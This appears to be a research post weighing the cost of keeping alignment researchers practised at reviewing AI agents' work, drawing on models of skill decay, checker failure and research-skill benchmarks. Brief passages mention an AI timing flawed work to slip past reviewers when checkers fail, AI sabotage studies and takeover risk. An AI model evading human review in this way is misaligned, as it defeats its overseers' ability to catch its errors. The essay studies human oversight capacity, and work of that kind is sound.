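Suppose a laboratory has 20 alignment researchers practise for four hours a week, 48 weeks a year. That takes 3,840 hours a year, about as much as two people work. At $150 an hour, it costs $576,000, which would buy 144,000 hours of an AI agent's work at $4 an hour. Both prices come from Chen and colleagues, whose agents outperformed researchers' ideas for fixing misbehaviour.

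### What else the money and hours could buy

The $4 covers only the use of the AI model. An hour on an H100, a processor widely used for AI, is priced at $2.50 in *TasteVal*, a test of AI models' research skill (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026). If every agent kept one H100 busy, each would cost $6.50 an hour, and the money would buy about 89,000 hours. At the $22 an hour that agents cost in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, it would buy about 26,000.

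Even 26,000 hours is a lot of research, since Chen and colleagues' main searches for fixes to ten kinds of misbehaviour took at most 2,400 agent-hours. But extra agent work gives people more results to check, so it is a poor substitute for practice if human review is already the bottleneck.

It is fairer to compare practice with extra reviewing. Suppose agents produce 1,600 results a year, 160 of them have a serious flaw, and reviewers catch 60% of the flaws. If a review takes four hours, the time spent on practice would cover a second review of 960 results. Those contain 96 flaws, of which the first reviewers missed about 38. The second reviewers would catch about 23 of these if their misses are independent of the first reviewers' misses. To match that, practice would have to raise the catch rate from 60% to about 74%, or prevent a fall of that size. The second reviewers would catch fewer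 if reviewers tend to miss the same flaws.

Computing costs are minor for small exercises, since 40 hours on one H100 costs $100. They could be large if researchers practised on experiments as big as those at a leading laboratory, and such exercises would also compete with real research for processors.

Staff may also dislike the practice. A researcher could resent spending a week on a problem that an agent solved last month, or worry about failing a test. No one seems to have surveyed alignment researchers about this. If one of the 20 resigned over it, the lab would lose another 1,920 hours a year, half as much time as the practice takes, until it found a replacement.

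### Why delay may matter more than money

A lab can raise more money, but it may not be able to get back lost time. Carlsmith worries that help from automation in other sciences could arrive after much of the time needed for alignment research is gone. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra described the dilemma of relying on AI for safety work. If people are "checking on everything all the time", they slow the work down, and if they aren't, they may hand the AIs the power to take over.

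Practice can cause more delay than its share of the working week suggests. In the simplest queueing model, results arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to review, and

average weeks from arrival to verdict = 1 ÷ (results the team can review per week − results arriving per week)

If a team can review ten results a week and eight arrive, a result waits half a week on average to be reviewed. Four hours of practice takes up a tenth of a 40-hour week, so the team can review only nine. The average wait then doubles to a full week. If nine results arrive each week instead of eight, the backlog keeps growing.

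The lab could hire more reviewers, but finding and training them may take months. It could also suspend practice whenever the queue gets long. In a busy lab, though, that could mean nobody ever practises.

### How much skill to hold in reserve

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation whose staff check work with the help of an automated checker that sometimes fails. The model has three main quantities:

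- K is human capability, the staff's trained ability to detect a particular kind of error without the checker.
- q is the share of that capability that survives from one period to the next.
- u is the capability that practice and training add.

They are related by

K next period = qK + u

The organisation can measure K by testing people without the checker on a mixture of flawed and sound work. The test uses a standard measure of detection called d′ ("d-prime"):

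d′ = z(share of flawed items flagged) − z(share of sound items flagged)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. If staff flag 50% of the flawed items and 5% of the sound ones, d′ is 0 − (−1.645), or 1.645. Gan and Gan square this number because independent sources of evidence then simply add up:

d′² = baseline + K + the checker's contribution

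Without the checker, d′² is 2.71 in this example. It would be 0.25 for people without the special training, so K, the difference, is 2.46. Catching 90% of flaws at the same false-alarm rate would take a K of 8.31, more than three times as much.

When the checker fails, new training takes time to help. If K* is the capability that a detection target requires, and new training first helps after L periods, the organisation must start with at least

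K = K* ÷ q^(L−1)

If 90% of capability survives each period and training takes four periods, staff need to start with 1.372 times the required capability. Training already under way can reduce this amount.

Gan and Gan then let the organisation choose u to minimise the cost of practice and training plus the expected harm from missed errors. The organisation knows that the checker may fail and counts all the harm. The table shows what happens after the checker has worked for a long time and then fails.

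| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

A better checker makes extra human skill less useful on ordinary days, so the organisation maintains less of it. This is reasonable if only the average matters. Over the long run, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, while the one with the worst misses 15.0%. But when their checkers are down, the first misses 41.3% and the second 23.0%. An organisation that wants to guarantee a minimum level of performance during failures has to set that minimum separately.

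The main conclusion depends on diminishing returns to evidence, meaning that human skill adds less when the checker is already good. In the model, this always holds if staff are allowed to flag more than about 2.3% of sound work. With a stricter limit and a weak checker, skill and the checker can make each other more valuable. The model also assumes that people know when the checker has failed, that they contribute independent evidence, and that nobody times errors to coincide with a failure, though an AI trying to get a flaw past reviewers would do so. The percentages come from illustrative inputs, not measurements of real teams.

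### How much skill a firm would pay for

Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, ask how much a profit-seeking firm should involve workers in tasks that AI does better. Their model covers two periods and uses these symbols:

- s is the worker's skill and α is the AI's capability, both measured as the share of a standard workload done correctly.
- π is the probability that the AI fails, in which case the worker does the task alone.
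- h is engagement, the share of the workflow that goes through the worker.
- δ is how strongly the worker's involvement affects output while the AI works.
- γ and φ are the rates at which workers lose and gain skill.

While the AI works, output is α + δh(s − α). Because s is below α, involving the worker lowers output. The firm would therefore do it only for the sake of future skill, which changes as follows:

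s next period = s + (1 − π)[h(φπ + γ) − γ](α − s)

Skill stays level when h equals γ ÷ (φπ + γ). With γ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5, as in one of the paper's examples, workers must take part in 57% of the work if the AI fails 45% of the time, 86% if it fails 10% of the time, and 98% if it fails 1% of the time. A more reliable AI gives workers less practice at working alone, so they must take part in more of the remaining work.

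The firm aims for a level of skill in the second period, s*, that satisfies

W′(s*) = λRπ₂ − λRδ ÷ [β(φπ₁ + γ)]

W′ is the extra wage for a little more skill, λ is the number of tasks in a full workload, and R is the revenue from each task done correctly. β is the weight the firm gives to next period's income, and the subscripts 1 and 2 mark the periods. The first term on the right is the revenue from extra skill when the AI fails, and the second is the output the firm gives up to build that skill.

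With the other values from the same example, a firm that expects the AI to fail 35% of the time aims for a skill of about 0.25, half the AI's first-period capability. If it expects failures 30% of the time, the target drops so low that the firm keeps nobody in practice. A more reliable AI therefore reduces how much skill this firm wants, but the AI's future capability, α₂, has no effect because it does not appear in the equation. The firm spends most on its least skilled workers, whose skill is cheapest to raise.

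These conclusions change when workers can move between two firms that pay the same wages. Each firm can then attract people by offering work that builds their skills. They have more reason to offer it to skilled workers just below the AI's level. A more capable AI now raises engagement, while a more reliable one can raise or lower it. For a lab, practice might therefore help with recruitment as well as cause resentment. But workers take their skills with them when they leave, and in one example a firm that trains nobody earns 7.73 per worker, while the rival that does the training earns 7.47.

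In a numerical study, Singh and colleagues found that their main results also hold when firms can offer bonuses above the market wage. However, the mixed effect of reliability depends on the assumption that people learn best from an AI that mostly works but sometimes fails. For alignment, the most important assumption is that failures are obvious. In this model, skill has no productive value while the AI works, but a real reviewer needs skill most when the AI has produced something plausible and wrong. A lab that considered only how often its agents break down would therefore invest too little in practising. Gan and Gan's model fits reviewing better because people also help catch errors while the checker works.

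### Fast and slow forgetting

How much practice is worthwhile depends largely on how quickly skills fade. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, a third model from 2026, AI assistance can reduce long-run productivity only if skill decays fast enough. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) fits decay rates to the meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues and finds that cognitive skills fade about twice as fast as physical ones. Those data include no research tasks, so a lab has to consider a range of decay rates.

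Suppose a lab wants its 20 reviewers to catch at least half of a certain kind of flaw without AI, while flagging no more than 5% of sound results. That requires a K of 2.46 in Gan and Gan's units. New training doesn't start to help until six months after the checker fails. Assuming each hour of practice adds 0.03 to a reviewer's K, about four hours a week is the right amount if skill fades fast.

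| | Capability halves every six months | Capability halves every two years |
|---|---|---|
| Share that survives a month (q) | 89% | 97% |
| K needed when the checker fails | 4.38 | 2.84 |
| Practice needed per reviewer per year | 191 hours | 32 hours |
| Annual cost for 20 reviewers | $574,000 | $97,000 |
| Flaws caught after a year without practice, starting from 69% | 31% | 57% |

If reviewers forget quickly, the whole $576,000 programme is only just enough, but if they forget slowly, about 40 minutes of practice a week is sufficient. Reviewers who start with a K of 4.38 could even skip practice for 15 months before their reserve became too small.

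The practice needed depends on the lab's target as well as on how fast reviewers forget. If the lab wanted reviewers to catch 90% of flaws, each would need more than 13 hours of practice a week with fast forgetting. The lab could instead accept more false alarms. Letting reviewers flag 20% of sound results during a failure lowers the K needed for a 90% target from 8.31 to 4.26, but people then have to recheck many sound results.

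The lab could find out roughly which column applies to it by testing a group of reviewers before and after a year without practice. Gan and Gan estimate that a test with 100 flawed and 100 sound cases measures d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. Two such tests would probably detect the drop of about 1.0 expected with fast forgetting, but could easily miss the drop of about 0.3 expected with slow forgetting. At 45 minutes a case, the two tests would take 300 hours, or about 8% of the annual practice time.

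### Will the skill soon be obsolete?

If AI soon becomes better than people at all research, the lab will have paid to maintain a skill it doesn't need. TasteVal, published in October 2026, provides some of the best evidence that this will happen. It tests how well models design experiments and draw conclusions from them. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight research tasks on subjects such as choosing training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. A separate coding agent ran the experiments, so the results did not depend on the models' ability to write code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100.

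At least two of 24 recruited experts attempted each task without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments, and the best attempt on each task was the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as this baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts'. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months.

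This is a strong argument against practising experimental design just to compete with AI on tasks that have quick, reliable scores. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of research. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts'. The experts had seen the rule, so this comparison favours them, and with only four tasks the drop could be due to chance. TasteVal also doesn't test whether models can choose problems worth solving.

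The models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was significant. The strongest experts measured how much scores varied between identical runs in their first experiment, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Reviewers need the experts' habit of checking for noise, but an automated check could do much of this, so humans may not keep the advantage for long.

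It will be hard to tell whether humans have better research taste than AI models. Anthropic built a test called TASTE from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers chose the better proposal in each pair. Anthropic estimates that researchers agree with the test's answers 77% of the time, so a model that disagrees with some answers could have either worse or better taste than the researchers.

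A lab that is unsure when a skill will become obsolete has reason to commit to practice one year at a time. If the skill gained from an hour's practice halves every six months, about three-quarters of the benefit comes within a year, so the lab loses little by stopping when the skill is no longer useful. Training a newcomer for several years is riskier, as is practice whose effects last a long time, although the lab needs less of that practice.

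### A critical period of six to twelve months

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, an ICML 2026 position paper, reports that some researchers and forecasters expect most alignment work to take place within a critical period of 6 to 12 months. If they are right, skills may not have time to fade much, and every hour of practice takes time from the most important work. Cotra gave similar figures in an October 2025 interview with Wiblin. She thought that using AI to solve the problems AI creates would require a window of at least six months or a year.

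In the example above, reviewers who can catch 69% of flaws when they stop practising would still catch 63% after six months if they forget slowly, but only 47% if they forget fast. If they forget slowly, the lab could sensibly suspend practice for the whole six months.

A short critical period would still require skilled reviewers when it begins. Reviewers who stopped practising two years earlier would catch 47% of flaws at the start if they forget slowly and 18% if they forget quickly. A short critical period is therefore a better reason to practise beforehand than not to practise, but nobody knows when it will start.

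*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* argues that structural barriers hold alignment research back more than a lack of capable AI does, and that automated alignment research will depend on building institutional capacity. The forecast of a short period assumes instead that progress will speed up as models improve. If the paper is right, alignment work may take much longer than a year, which leaves more time for skills to fade. Institutions would probably need skilled reviewers, but the argument supports spending on institutions in general at least as much as it supports practice.

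### Senior judgement and better checking tools

Even if human skill stays valuable, routine practice may be the wrong way to pay for it. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, divides alignment research into four kinds of work:

- carrying out well-specified tasks, such as running a benchmark
- open-ended technical work, such as adapting a method to a new setting
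- formalisation, which means turning a vague concern into a precise question
- strategic judgement about which directions matter

In March, Africa wrote that he expected AI to do nearly all well-specified work within 6 to 12 months, but to take at least 18 months to automate research taste. He would stop funding people whose main job is to run experiments, and spend heavily on senior researchers with good judgement and on infrastructure for them. He thought new ways of checking claims about alignment would speed up the most difficult work more than anything else.

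The essay relies mainly on conversations with researchers and on benchmark trends. Africa calls the quantitative evidence on formalisation "thin" and says he has low confidence in hiring many more people with good taste. The advice is still useful for choosing what to practise. An afternoon spent deciding what a surprising result means is much easier to justify than one spent fixing software installations.

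At $150 an hour, the practice budget would pay for two more full-time researchers, though senior people may cost more. The new researchers could help a great deal with setting directions. But Africa's plan depends on a supply of people with good judgement. If researchers acquire judgement partly by running experiments, a field that stops paying for that work may later run short of such people.

An organisation may not have to choose between practice and better tools, because it could pay for both and still reduce its overall cost. In Gan and Gan's example, the organisation's cost per period, including harm from errors, is 1.203 with the intermediate checker and 0.701 with the best one. Guaranteeing that staff can always catch half of the errors without the best checker adds 0.106. The total, 0.807, is a third lower than with the intermediate checker, though the model leaves out the price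 of the checker.

### Insurance, slow rebuilding and newcomers

Human skill is most valuable for catching the mistakes that Bowkis and colleagues expect similarly trained agents to share. Suppose three AI checkers each miss 10% of flaws. If their misses are independent, only one flaw in a thousand gets past all three. But if every AI checker misses the same 5% of flaws, at least 5% will get through however many checkers the lab adds. A person who caught half of those would reduce that minimum to 2.5%.

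Hands-on practice works as insurance only if people notice things that AI misses. The sabotage study by Shenoy and colleagues offers a little evidence that they do, but people and AI also missed many of the same flaws, so practice may not help in the most serious cases. It is also less valuable if reviewers get their ideas from the same agents.

Unlike a checker going offline, a shared failure may give no warning. Gan and Gan suggest regularly testing the checker on new cases, drawn from current work, whose answers are already known. Skilled people would probably have to prepare some of those cases, which is another use for their skills.

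Another reason to keep reviewers in practice is that lost skills are slow to rebuild. The lab could save money by letting skills lapse and retraining people after something goes wrong, but this works only if retraining is quick. In the example with fast forgetting, new training takes six months to help, and each reviewer needs 191 hours of practice a year. If training helped within a month, each would need 107 hours. People often relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, so experienced reviewers might need a smaller reserve than newcomers.

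Newcomers need hands-on training whether or not their senior colleagues practise. If five of the 20 researchers are newcomers who would do the practice hours anyway, including the other 15 costs an extra $432,000. The two groups could share some exercises and discussions. This argument is weaker if a lab plans to hire few people, or expects the skill to become obsolete before newcomers have learned it.

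### Comparing the four regimes

The hours in the table are illustrative amounts for one researcher. "Errors caught" means errors in the lab's real research, not planted ones.

| Regime | Hours per year | Skill exercised | Feedback | Errors caught | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing games and planted errors | 48 (12 a quarter) | Mainly finding flaws; games also involve designing tests | Within hours, with known answers | Almost none | Weak: simulators teach skills in other fields, but one small study of auditors found no improvement |
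| Reserved problems | 80 (one ten-day block) | Choosing questions, designing and debugging experiments, deciding when to stop | Quick for solved problems, slow or absent for live ones | A few, when people and agents disagree | Very weak: no direct test |
| Reproducing AI results | 64 (eight days) | Debugging and filling gaps in methods; less choice of question | Fairly quick, but disagreements need investigation | Probably the most, especially in results that matter for a release | Weak for keeping skills; stronger for catching errors |
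| Rotation | 400 (ten weeks) | Nearly all research skills, if people do the work themselves | From experiments and colleagues, often over weeks | Some, in the course of other work | Moderate that recent practice helps people do a task; none that it helps them judge one |

Four hours a week comes to 192 hours a year, exactly enough for the first three regimes at these amounts but less than half of a ten-week rotation. A rotation would cost $60,000 per person, or $1.2 million for all 20, but it also produces research that the lab can use. If that research is worth half as much as the work the person would otherwise have done, the net cost is $30,000 per person. Reproduction also recovers some of its cost, because it checks results that the lab would have had to check anyway. Auditing games recover almost none, but they take the least time and can be scheduled around a release decision.
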